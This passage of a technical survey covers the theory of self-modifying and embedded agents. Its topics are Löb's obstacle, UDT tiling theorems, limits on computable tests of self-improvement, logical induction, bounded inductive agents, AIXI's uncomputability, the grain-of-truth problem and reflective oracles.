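Löb's theorem needs derivability conditions that probabilistic beliefs don't generally satisfy. Suppose an agent "accepts" whatever it considers at least 99% likely. If it assigns 99% probability to P and to "if P, then Q", the probability of Q may be only 98%, so the agent can accept both premises without accepting the conclusion, which violates D2. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that settles for being very likely right about its successor may therefore escape the obstacle.

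Escaping Löb's theorem does not make trust justified, though. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a probabilistic system to avoid the obstacle, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it procrastinates in almost the same way as the agent that relies on proofs. Armstrong didn't show that any probabilistic agent tiles, but Demski, Hsia and Rapoport try to.

An agent that maximises expected utility can have reasons to rewrite itself that have nothing to do with logic. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying earns $45 on average. An agent that considers only its present situation will refuse to pay once it sees heads, so before the toss it would like to rewrite itself into one that pays. An agent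 that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) pays even after seeing heads, so it doesn't need the rewrite.

UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy for all situations at once. Demski and colleagues prove in a few lines that it never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy if payoffs depend only on outward behaviour. They find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has already chosen all its later actions isn't trusting a successor to choose them.

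UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately, which can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and then chooses again knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it is more than two-thirds confident that its other choice is red, it chooses red. Such an agent would have a reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent, so a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to exclude cases like this. The main theorem of Demski and colleagues makes five assumptions:

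| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A self-modifying action fixes exactly one other choice, and does not fix it to another self-modification |
| Fine-grained fairness | Fixing a later choice is worth the same as behaving identically now and making that choice later anyway |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects the later choice that belongs to the best pair of choices, described only in those words, to be worth at least as much as if it could name that choice |
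| Action coordination | The later choice that looks best on its own belongs to the best pair of choices |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0 |

Suppose Emmy is a UDT 1.0 agent and can rewire herself today so that she will do x tomorrow:

1. By fairness, rewiring is worth the same as acting identically today without rewiring, and doing x tomorrow anyway.
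2. This is worth no more than the best available pair of choices for today and tomorrow, where today's choice involves no rewiring.
3. By faith in joint argmax, she does at least as well if she makes today's choice from the best pair and knows only that tomorrow's choice will belong to such a pair.
4. By coordination, she can describe tomorrow's choice simply as the one that will look best to her then.
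5. She is already certain that she will choose in this way, so assuming it changes nothing. Some action today without rewiring is therefore at least as good as rewiring.

The result respects the Vingean principle because Emmy uses only the rule by which she will choose tomorrow, without knowing what she will choose. Demski and colleagues say it only barely does, because faith in joint argmax requires her to estimate the value of tomorrow's choice as well as if she knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. The theorem also assumes that she can reason about expected values she will calculate later, which raises problems of self-reference again. *Tiling Without Omniscience* replaces faith in joint argmax with a weaker assumption that allows an error, provided the error disappears on average as the agent learns.

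Demski and colleagues hope to extend their result to agents based on logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and improve them over time. In a comment on his post, Payor describes the kind of self-trust these algorithms have. If a logical inductor learns that a later version of itself will assign probability p to an event, its own probability for the event approaches p. This holds only in the long run, however. Payor warns that it allows a finite number of serious errors along the way, and Emmy might have to decide about S during one of them.

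Eisenstat proved a tiling result for agents of this kind. In the long run, and up to a small error, the inductor expects its own future actions to do at least as well as any other sequence of actions that a program can compute efficiently. The result requires that a fixed number of initial actions always determine the utility almost completely. The goal of pressing the button at some time does not meet this condition, because however many days the agent has waited, it could still succeed or fail.

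### Tests for proposed rewrites

Instead of reasoning about a successor's rule, an agent could put every proposed rewrite through an automatic test. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider a test that takes the current program p and a proposed replacement q, always halts, and either accepts or rejects q. They call the test sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. In their simplest example, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 if it outputs anything else or never halts. They prove that no computable test is both sound and complete:

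1. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that its score is 0.
2. By the recursion theorem, we can write a program q that has its own source code. Let q run the test on the pair (p, q), then output 0 if the test accepts and 1 if it rejects.
3. If the test accepts q, then q scores 0 and is no improvement, so the test is unsound.
4. If the test rejects q, then q scores 1 and is an improvement, so the test is incomplete.

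Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the techniques are classical and that this theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their result about searching for improvements goes further. In it, a search program receives the code of a proposal generator and has to find just one improvement, if any exists. They construct a generator that proposes one special program and otherwise only copies of p. The special program outputs 0 if the search selects it and 1 otherwise. It is therefore not an improvement if the search selects it, but it is the only improvement if the search selects something else or nothing.

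Adding randomness to the test doesn't help. If a test tosses coins and is wrong at most a third of the time, another program can go through all possible tosses and take the more probable answer, which gives a test that is always right. Keeping the test secret may prevent a proposer from writing q, but q still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a test that consults a human, since that isn't a computable procedure, so it leaves open whether a human would do better.

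A test can easily be sound if it doesn't have to be complete. For example, it can accept q only when q comes with a proof, in a fixed sound theory, that q is an improvement. When p is a program that outputs 0, a proposer can state how many steps q needs to output 1, and the test can run q for that many steps and check. Every improvement on this p then has a certificate that the test would accept. Cases where p runs forever are harder, because showing that q is an improvement then requires a proof that p never outputs 1, and no sound theory proves this for every such p. Moser and colleagues show that a test of this kind must miss infinitely many improvements, but it can still accept infinitely many others.

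We can also make the test complete by changing what it measures. Suppose that a program scores only for what it outputs within a time limit and that there are finitely many proposals. The test can then run every proposal up to the limit. A program like q can't defeat it, because q would have to run the whole test first and would exceed the limit.

The drawback is that the test now measures something different from real improvement. Moser and colleagues illustrate this with a series of programs. The original program solves all ten tasks, but too slowly for the time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each new version solves one more task within the limit but can no longer solve another at all. The test accepts all five updates, which raise the measured score from 0 to 5 but reduce the number of tasks the program can solve, given enough time, from 10 to 5. An occasional test with a longer time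 limit would have revealed the losses.

### Gödel machines and agents that experiment

The best-known design for an agent that requires proof is Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 Gödel machine. It searches for proofs while it works, and can rewrite any part of its own code once it proves that the rewrite raises its expected utility.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Löbian obstacle also affects this machine. It can't prove that a new version with the same theory would be reliable, because it can't prove that the theory is consistent. It also has to prove that rewriting itself is strictly better than carrying on as before, and it can't do that either. If the theory were inconsistent, the existing machine could prove any action to be an improvement and might happen to choose the best one, and the machine can't rule this out. Their argument concerns rewrites that the machine would have to justify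 by trusting proofs it hasn't found yet.

Jenny Zhang and colleagues adapted the Gödel machine's name for their Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a coding agent that uses a language model to rewrite its own code. It tests each new version on programming problems and keeps an archive of versions that it can build on. It never has to prove anything about its successors, so the Löbian obstacle does not apply. But a system that judges its rewrites by timed tests can still go wrong in the same way as the series of programs with ten tasks, because that series involves no proofs, self-reference or adversary.

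Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect self-improving systems to use it when they need very high confidence in some property of a successor's code. If they are right, an agent might learn about most things by experiment and still face the obstacle when it decides whether to rewrite itself. However, they are predicting how people or machines will design such systems, and an agent could also accept less confidence.

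An agent that relies on experience has a different problem with permanent changes. Demski and colleagues point out that it can't learn how good such a change is, because some of the consequences are always still to come. If Emmy tries S for a thousand days, she learns that the tank doesn't overflow during that time. To expect the same in later years, she has to assume that they will resemble the trial, which probably didn't include a once-in-a-century flood.

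## Probabilities for unproved mathematical statements

Whether the tank overflows under S depends on the weather and on how S responds. Emmy can treat the rainfall as random, but S's code already determines its response to any given rainfall. Her doubt about that response is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from things she already knows. She may be able to reduce it by thinking, but not by collecting more rainfall data. Levine points out that FairBot and its bounded versions can only distinguish between finding a proof within their budget and not finding one. An agent that has to act before it finds a proof could use a probability instead.

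### Why probability theory assumes omniscience

One law of probability is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who obeys the law must then be as sure of the claim as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she has never calculated the digit. I. J. Good noticed this problem in 1950.

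The usual argument for the laws of probability also requires people to know every logical fact. According to this argument, someone who breaks the laws will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can also take money without risk from anyone who prices a bet on it at 10 cents, and could do the same with any other logical fact the bettor doesn't know.

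An agent that met this standard and knew its source code and input would know its action before it deliberated, because the source code and input determine the action. It would then assign probability 0 to every other action, which is what caused the trouble with conditional probabilities in the five-and-ten problem.

### No program computes a coherent assignment

Call an assignment of probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, no program computes a coherent assignment that gives probability 1 to every theorem of PA. Suppose there were such a program, and that it could calculate Pr(φ) to any accuracy for every sentence φ:

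1. Go through all the sentences in order, keeping either φ or not-φ each time. Let σ be the conjunction of the sentences kept so far, and suppose Pr(σ) is above 0.
2. By coherence, Pr(σ) = Pr(σ and φ) + Pr(σ and not-φ), so at least one of the two terms is above 0. Calculate both more and more accurately until one of them is clearly above 0, and keep the corresponding sentence.
3. The sentences we keep never contradict one another, because a contradiction has probability 0. They include every theorem of PA, because the negation of a theorem also has probability 0.
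4. We now have a program that decides membership in a complete and consistent extension of PA. Rosser's form of the first incompleteness theorem rules this out.

An assignment that gives probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic cannot be defined in arithmetic, because "has probability 1" would then define truth, contrary to Tarski's theorem. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), which studies the limits of computable inductive logics, draws on work by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir on this stronger condition.

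However, a program can keep revising its probabilities so that they approach a coherent assignment, as long as it can't compute how close they are. Garrabrant and colleagues take this route. They acknowledge that the probabilities cannot also approach 1 for every true statement of the form "for every number x, such-and-such holds", where a program can check each case. If they did, a machine with a halting oracle could calculate their limits and use the four steps above to complete PA plus all these true statements. A version of Rosser's theorem for such machines rules this out.

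### Prices and traders

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a stock market. On day n, a program publishes a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for each sentence φ. A share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A theorem prover gradually lists the theorems of PA. On day n, for example, it might list all those with proofs of at most n characters.

A trader is a program that produces a strategy each day for buying and selling shares at the published prices. It is efficient if it runs in time polynomial in n on day n. The size of its orders must vary continuously with the prices, so it can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents.

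A trader's holdings on day n have a value under each labelling of sentences as true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems listed by day n. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and labellings, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem prover lists the sentence on day t, the trader has risked at most t/2 dollars by then. It gains 50 cents every day after that, forever, so this market is not a logical inductor.

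A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never decides. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. Ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, every remaining labelling makes at least one of the two sentences true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

### How the program sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists. Their program works as follows:

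1. It lists all efficient traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit.
2. It gives each trader budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down the trader's orders so that it can never lose more than its budget.
3. It combines all of these into one large firm, in which trader k with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^(−k−b). If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too.
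4. Each day, it searches for prices at which the firm's orders would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences are true. The firm's total gain therefore stays below $1 forever, and no efficient trader exploits the market.

The last step requires that such prices exist. An adjustment rule adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also guarantees that correct public forecasts exist, implies that this rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares priced at $1 and sells only shares priced at $0, so it can't gain. For example, if the firm orders 0.6 − p shares of a sentence at price p, the unchanged price is 0.6, where the firm orders nothing.

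The program finds a close enough approximation by brute force. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues concede in a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), that the way the program updates its beliefs is not very transparent.

### What a logical inductor learns

The table lists some of the main theorems about logical inductors over PA, assuming that PA is consistent. In the table, φ₁, φ₂, … is a sequence of sentences for which a program can write down φₙ in time polynomial in n, and "approaches" refers to the limit as n grows.

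| Property | Statement |
|---|---|
| Convergence | For each sentence φ, Pₙ(φ) approaches a limit P∞(φ) |
| Coherence in the limit | P∞ is coherent and gives probability 1 to every theorem of PA |
| Non-dogmatism | P∞(φ) is below 1 unless PA proves φ, and above 0 unless PA refutes φ |
| Learning provable patterns | If PA proves every φₙ, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1 |
| Learning frequencies | If PA decides every φₙ, and the proportion of true sentences tends to p however a trader selects infinitely many of them, then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches p |
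| Self-knowledge | The price on day n of "Pₙ(φₙ) is between a and b" approaches 1 over the days when this is true by more than a small margin, and 0 over the days when it is false by more than that margin |
| Agreement with later prices | If f(n) is a later day that is easy enough to calculate, the difference between Pₙ(φₙ) and the expected value, on day n, of the price on day f(n) approaches 0 |

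The theorem about provable patterns shows that a statement's price can be close to $1 before the statement is proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA can establish this only by running the program on each input separately. Let φₙ be the statement that it outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. For large n, the price of φₙ is close to $1 by day n, even though a proof may take far longer than n days to appear. If the day-n price of φₙ were below 99 cents for infinitely many n, a trader could buy a share on such a day, wait for the proof, and repeat, gaining at least a cent each time and never risking more than $1.

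As an example of learning frequencies, let φₙ be the statement "the digit of π at position g(n) is a 7", where g grows so fast that no efficient trader can predict the digit. If 7s make up a tenth of every selection of these digits that a trader can make, the price of φₙ on day n approaches 10 cents. Each statement's price later moves to $0 or $1 as the theorem prover disproves or proves it.

Prices can also reflect a limited trust in PA. For every computable function f, however fast it grows, the day-n price of "no proof with at most f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from PA" approaches 1. But PA neither proves nor refutes Con(PA), so the limiting price of Con(PA) is strictly between 0 and 1. The same kind of trust extends to stronger theories, such as the set theory ZFC, if they are consistent.

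Trust in later prices resembles the reflection principle, with "will have a price above p" in place of "is provable". Let w be a number that is 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is at most p, rises continuously with that price, and reaches 1 slightly above p. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that on day n, the inductor's expected value of w × (1 if φₙ is true, 0 if not) is at least p times its expected value of w, apart from an error that approaches 0. Roughly, on day n the inductor assigns φₙ a probability of at least 95%, conditional on its later price exceeding 95%. However, when the expected value of w is close to 0, the error can be large by comparison, and the inequality then gives little information.

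### A sentence about its own price

The diagonal lemma gives a sentence χₙ that PA proves equivalent to "Pₙ(χₙ) is below 0.5". If the price of a share in χₙ on day n is below 50 cents, χₙ is true and the share is worth $1. Otherwise, χₙ is false and the share is worth nothing.

| Price on day n | A share is worth | A trader can gain 60 cents or more by |
|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | $1 | buying |
| 60 cents | $0 | selling |

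If the price were 40 cents or less on infinitely many days, a trader that bought on those days would exploit the market. The same argument works for prices any fixed distance from 50 cents, so Pₙ(χₙ) approaches 0.5.

A share bought at 49.9999 cents is still worth about twice its price. If the price were always slightly below 50 cents, a trader could buy every day and get rich. The price must therefore also reach 50 cents or more on some days, in a pattern no efficient trader can profit from. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the fraction of true sentences among χ₁, …, χₙ comes arbitrarily close to one half infinitely often.

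If a trader changes continuously from buying to selling as the price rises, there must be a price at which it orders nothing. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would have no such price, just as no announced probability is correct for the agent who goes left whenever she hears a probability below 0.5.

Such sentences also show why trust in later prices has to be approximate. Let φ be the sentence "The price of φ on day f(n) will be below 0.5". Given that the later price is exactly 0.5, φ is false, so its probability should be 0. Given only that the later price is very close to 0.5, possibly on either side, a probability of about one half is reasonable.

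### A probabilistic truth predicate

Three years earlier, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász had looked for a coherent assignment Pr that could describe itself. They added a symbol for Pr to the language and required, for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

If a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1.

They proved that an assignment with this property exists and can give probability 1 to all the axioms of a theory such as PA. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. A truth predicate has to be exactly right about every sentence, while this symbol only has to be right to within an arbitrarily small margin.

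The sentence G, equivalent to "Pr(G) < 1", shows that the assignment can be slightly wrong about its own probabilities. If Pr(G) were below 1, the requirement would give probability 1 to "Pr(G) < 1", and so to G, which is a contradiction. So Pr(G) = 1. But then "Pr(G) < 1" also has probability 1, although it is false. The assignment also gives probability 1 to "Pr(G) > 0.99", "Pr(G) > 0.999" and so on.

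The proof uses a fixed-point theorem and gives no way to calculate the probabilities. The theorem about coherent assignments implies that no program could calculate them exactly. Logical induction is computable, but its probabilities need not be coherent on any particular day.

*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) studies axioms for probabilities that can apply to statements about those same probabilities. It considers adding to a theory S the principle that whatever S proves has probability 1. This resembles the reflection principle, but a statement with probability 1 need not be true, so one might hope that adding the principle doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorems. An agent could then be certain of everything its theory proves without the theory proving that the agent is right to be certain.

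### What the guarantees leave open

As Payor warned, a logical inductor can make a finite number of serious errors, and Emmy can't learn from the theorems when these will end. For example, the market is still a logical inductor if every price is set to 0 on day 23. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a task will need, and no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm also has no method for deciding which questions deserve more thought.

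Its estimates for actions Emmy never takes may be poor even in the long run. Suppose she takes the $5 every day. The prices of "Emmy takes the $10 today" and "Emmy takes the $10 today and gets $10" then both approach 0. To estimate what taking the $10 would bring her, she divides the second price by the first. If the first is 0.001 and the second is 0.0001, each is within 0.001 of the correct value, but their ratio implies only a 10% chance of getting $10. The theorems in the table guarantee that the errors in the prices shrink, but not that the ratio becomes correct.

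Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor over PA on a sentence ψ gives a logical inductor over PA with ψ as an extra axiom. This helps when ψ is consistent with PA. But if Emmy's code returns 5, PA refutes "Emmy's code returns 10", and adding that sentence makes the theory inconsistent. After some day, no labelling agrees with the listed theorems, so no trader can gain without limit, and any computable prices meet the criterion. Random exploration would give Emmy evidence about the $10, but with the drawbacks that appeared in the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge.

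### Agents that test promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a theory of choice that doesn't assume logical omniscience. Its agents face a sequence of decisions and consider hypotheses that recommend options and promise rewards. Roughly, a *bounded rational inductive agent* tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those that keep their promises of high rewards.

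Suppose Emmy faces the five-and-ten problem every day and so far has always taken the $5. Consider three hypotheses:

| Recommendation | Promise | Reward when tested |
|---|---|---|
| Take the $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Take the $5 | $1,000 | $5 |
| Take the $10 | $10 | $10 |

The hypothesis that promises $1,000 falls $995 short in every test, so Emmy learns not to follow it. The other two keep their promises, and the one that recommends the $10 promises more, so she comes to take the $10. A spurious proof that the $10 is worth nothing can't prevent this. A hypothesis might recommend the $5 because of the proof, but it still couldn't keep a promise of more than $5.

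Emmy doesn't need to work out what would happen if her code returned something it doesn't, because on test days it does return 10. The tests can also become rarer over time. If she tested a hypothesis only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, she would test it infinitely often but only 20 times in the first million days.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their agents learn to value random and pseudorandom lotteries at their expected reward. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if some hard-to-calculate digit of π is a 7. If such digits behave like random ones, the agent values the ticket at 10 cents in the long run. A hypothesis that recommends the ticket and predicts a reward of 30 cents overestimates by 20 cents on average, while one that predicts 10 cents does not overestimate on average. The agent comes to prefer the ticket to a guaranteed 5 cents, but not to a guaranteed 20 cents.

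The theory also applies when the environment predicts the agent. In repeated Newcomb's problems, suppose the agent's code determines when it tests each choice, and the predictor runs all of that code. The predictor then foresees each test, so the agent gets $1,000,000 when it tests taking one box and $1,000 when it tests taking both, and it learns to take one box. If the tests depended on coin tosses that the predictor couldn't see, they would no longer reveal the connection between the agent's choice and the contents of the box.

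This method relies on repeated decisions and on tests that the agent can survive. A hypothesis might include a recommendation to open the inlet of Emmy's tank and a prediction of a large reward, and she would have to flood the tank to find out that the prediction was false. She also cannot repeatedly test a permanent handover to S.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem about the strategies these agents can converge to when they play against one another. A folk theorem is a result that many patterns of play can last, often including both cooperation and mutual defection. Knowing that the players are rational in this sense is therefore not enough to predict what they will do.

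## Predicting a world that contains other predictors

To predict the other players, Emmy could use the usual Bayesian method. She lists the worlds she might be in, gives each one a prior probability, and updates these probabilities as she observes more. This works best if the true world is on her list. But if that world contains Emmy, or other agents that predict as she does, her list must include worlds with predictors as powerful as she is.

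### AIXI

AIXI, Hutter's model of a dualistic agent, applies this method to a very long list of environments. At each step it chooses an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In Leike and Hutter (2015), *On the Computability of AIXI*, an environment assigns probabilities to percepts, given the actions so far. The list contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, which means the program produces better and better lower estimates but doesn't indicate how close they are.

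Each environment ν has a prior weight w_ν above 0, and the weights sum to at most 1. A common choice gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. AIXI predicts with the weighted sum

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ w_ν × ν(percepts | actions)

and takes the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, usually counting later rewards for less.

The predictions follow Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction. If a computable process produces the data, they converge to the correct probabilities. No program can do as well:

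1. Suppose a program predicts bits, and on every computable sequence its probability for the bit that comes next approaches 1.
2. Write a second program that calculates, at each step, the first program's probability for a 1 to within 0.1. It outputs 1 if the result is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise.
3. The first program never gives more than 0.6 to the bit that comes next, even though the sequence is computable. This is a contradiction.

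AIXI has to be uncomputable to predict every environment on its list, and this keeps AIXI itself off the list. An environment that contained AIXI would have to produce its actions. A program that could approximate the probabilities of those actions from below could also calculate the actions, by waiting until one probability rose above one half. AIXI's actions are uncomputable, so no environment on the list gives AIXI's action in every situation.

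Leike and Hutter also ask how uncomputable AIXI is. A question is limit-computable if a program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. The halting problem is limit-computable, because a program can answer "no" and change this to "yes" if it sees the other program halt. Whether a program halts on *every* input is a harder question that isn't limit-computable. The table shows where AIXI belongs when its future is unlimited and later rewards count for less:

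| How AIXI calculates the value of an action | Choosing an optimal action | Coming within a fixed margin of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Original definition | Not limit-computable | Not limit-computable |
| Recursive definition | At least as hard as the halting problem | Limit-computable, but at least as hard as the halting problem |

The original definition is harder because it counts only futures in which the percepts never stop. Choosing the optimal action is also difficult because two actions may have exactly the same value, and no finite calculation can confirm a tie. The lower bounds hold for particular versions of the prior.

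### When actions count as evidence

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a simple way to include AIXI's own actions in its model. Their *joint AIXI* assumes that a single process produces the whole sequence of actions and percepts. It predicts the next percept by conditioning on everything so far, including the action it has just chosen. Its actions therefore count as evidence about which process is running, so it gives more weight to processes that predicted them well. In ordinary AIXI, only percepts change the weights.

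As a result, joint AIXI can fail to learn a trivial environment. Suppose each action is 0 or 1, and the environment copies it as the reward. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct reward infinitely often falls below some fixed number less than 1. If this number were 0.9, then after 100 such steps joint AIXI would have given the actual rewards a total probability below 0.00003. Ordinary AIXI does not have this problem because its prior gives the copying environment some weight w, so the actual rewards always have a total probability of at least w.

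The harmful action sequences must be uncomputable. If a program could produce the actions, another program could produce both the actions and the environment's copies of them, and joint AIXI would learn to predict both. For example, joint AIXI learns the copying environment if it always chooses 1, which is also the best policy there.

Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as if an adversary chose them. Joint AIXI does not draw its actions from its own model, so they found no useful guarantee that the model predicts them. Their theorem is about what joint AIXI predicts after certain actions, and they don't know whether it would ever choose a harmful sequence of actions.

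Normalising joint AIXI's predictions removes the failure. Its probabilities for the next symbol can sum to less than 1, because some processes may stop producing symbols. Normalising divides each probability by their sum, so 0.6 for a 1 and 0.2 for a 0 become 0.75 and 0.25. Joint AIXI then learns to predict every deterministic environment on its list, whatever the actions, as long as the percepts never stop. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether this extends to environments that involve chance, but they think it unlikely.

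### The grain-of-truth problem

In games, every player may be a Bayesian trying to predict the others. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied infinitely repeated games in which the players know their own payoffs and see each other's actions. They proved that Bayesian players eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The theorem requires each player's prior to contain a "grain of truth", which in its simplest form means that the prior gives positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use.

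This requirement is hard to meet because those strategies are themselves best responses to beliefs, so the class of strategies must also contain the best responses to beliefs about the class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a fixed step or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. One strategy has no fixed step and defects only after the other player does. A Bayesian who believes that her opponent uses one of these strategies has a best response in the same class. But if we add the strategy that copies the opponent's last move, some best responses are no longer in the class.

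No prior can give positive probability to every possible strategy, because there are uncountably many. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a class of strategies that is large enough to be interesting and still contains its own best responses.

John Nachbar proved in 1997 that no class of strategies can have certain attractive properties together. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) states his result for infinitely repeated games that meet two conditions. No player has an action that is at least as good as every alternative whatever the others do, and the most a player can guarantee herself with a fixed action is less than the lowest reward the others can hold her to.

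Matching pennies meets both conditions. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first gets 1 if the choices match, the second gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. A fixed choice guarantees only 0, but a player who knows her opponent's strategy can always get at least 1/2 on average. In games like this, no class of strategies has all of these properties:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
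- **Caution and symmetry:** the class still contains a strategy after simple changes to it, such as swapping heads and tails.
- **Purity:** for some fixed ε above 0, every randomising strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart in the class. The counterpart takes only actions to which the randomising strategy gives a probability above ε.
- **Consistency:** each player always has a strategy in the class that is within ε of a best response.

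A diagonal argument shows how these properties conflict. Suppose the first player's strategy s is deterministic. By symmetry, the class contains an opponent who always does the opposite of s, so s loses every round. The first player could win every round if she had learned to predict this opponent, so s is not close to a best response.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young published another impossibility result in 2001. They add a small random amount to each payoff, drawn from a continuous distribution. With probability 1, the players then fail to learn to predict each other and do not converge to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected value for her. The random amounts give such a tie probability zero, so neither player randomises. If they also learned to predict each other, one of them would be losing rounds she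 could win by switching her choice.

### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced a device that lets agents predict other agents with the same powers. A halting oracle answers questions only about ordinary programs, so a machine with a halting oracle cannot, in general, predict another machine that has one.

Let T be a machine that can toss coins and consult an oracle O. A query (T, x, p) asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with a probability greater than p, where p is a rational number between 0 and 1. O returns 1 for yes or 0 for no, and may choose its answer at random, independently each time. Leike and colleagues call O reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

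- If T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p, O returns 1.
- If T outputs 0 on x with probability greater than 1 − p, O returns 0.

In all other cases O may return either answer, with any probability. The probabilities in the conditions are T's probabilities when it uses O, so O must answer correctly even about machines that depend on its own answers.

Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. O must return 1 if p is below 0.3 and 0 if p is above 0.5. For values in between, it may return either answer or choose at random. Fallenstein and colleagues, and later Wyeth and colleagues, use a stricter definition, in which O has a single cutoff q for each machine and input. Here q lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and O returns 1 when p is below q and 0 when p is above q. It can randomise only when p equals q.

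### The machine that does the opposite

By the recursion theorem, a machine T can query O about T itself. Suppose T queries whether it will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if O returns 1, and 1 if O returns 0. If O returns 1 with probability r, then T outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

1. If r is below 1/2, T outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2. O must then return 1 for certain, so r is 1, which is a contradiction.
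2. If r is above 1/2, T outputs 0 with a probability above 1/2. O must then return 0 for certain, so r is 0, which is also a contradiction.
3. So r is exactly 1/2, and T outputs 0 and 1 equally often.

T reacts to O's answer, which can vary and is T's only source of randomness. By contrast, the agent who goes left whenever she hears a probability below 0.5 always reacts in the same way to the same number, and no announced probability is correct for her.

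### Why a reflective oracle exists

The argument about T settles one query, but O has to be consistent about all machines at once. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this is possible with a fixed-point theorem that Ky Fan published in 1952, which extends an earlier theorem of Shizuo Kakutani:

1. Take two tables. One lists, for each query, the probability that the oracle returns 1. The other lists, for each machine, a supposed probability that it outputs 1. The machine's input is part of its starting state.
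2. Use the tables to construct new ones. If a machine's supposed probability is above p, the new answer is 1, and if it is below p, the new answer is 0. If it equals p, any probability of returning 1 is allowed.
3. Update each machine's probability by looking one step ahead. If the machine tosses a fair coin, for example, its new probability is the average of the old probabilities for the two states it could enter. If it consults the oracle, the average uses the oracle's probabilities as weights.
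4. The theorem shows that some pair of tables is among its own updates. The oracle in this pair is reflective.

The theorem covers rules that allow many results from one starting point, but those results must form a convex set and include the limits of nearby results. This is why the oracle must be free to randomise when the probability equals p. If it had to return 1 in that case, for instance, it would have no consistent answer for the machine that does the opposite.

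### Limit-computable oracles and deadlines

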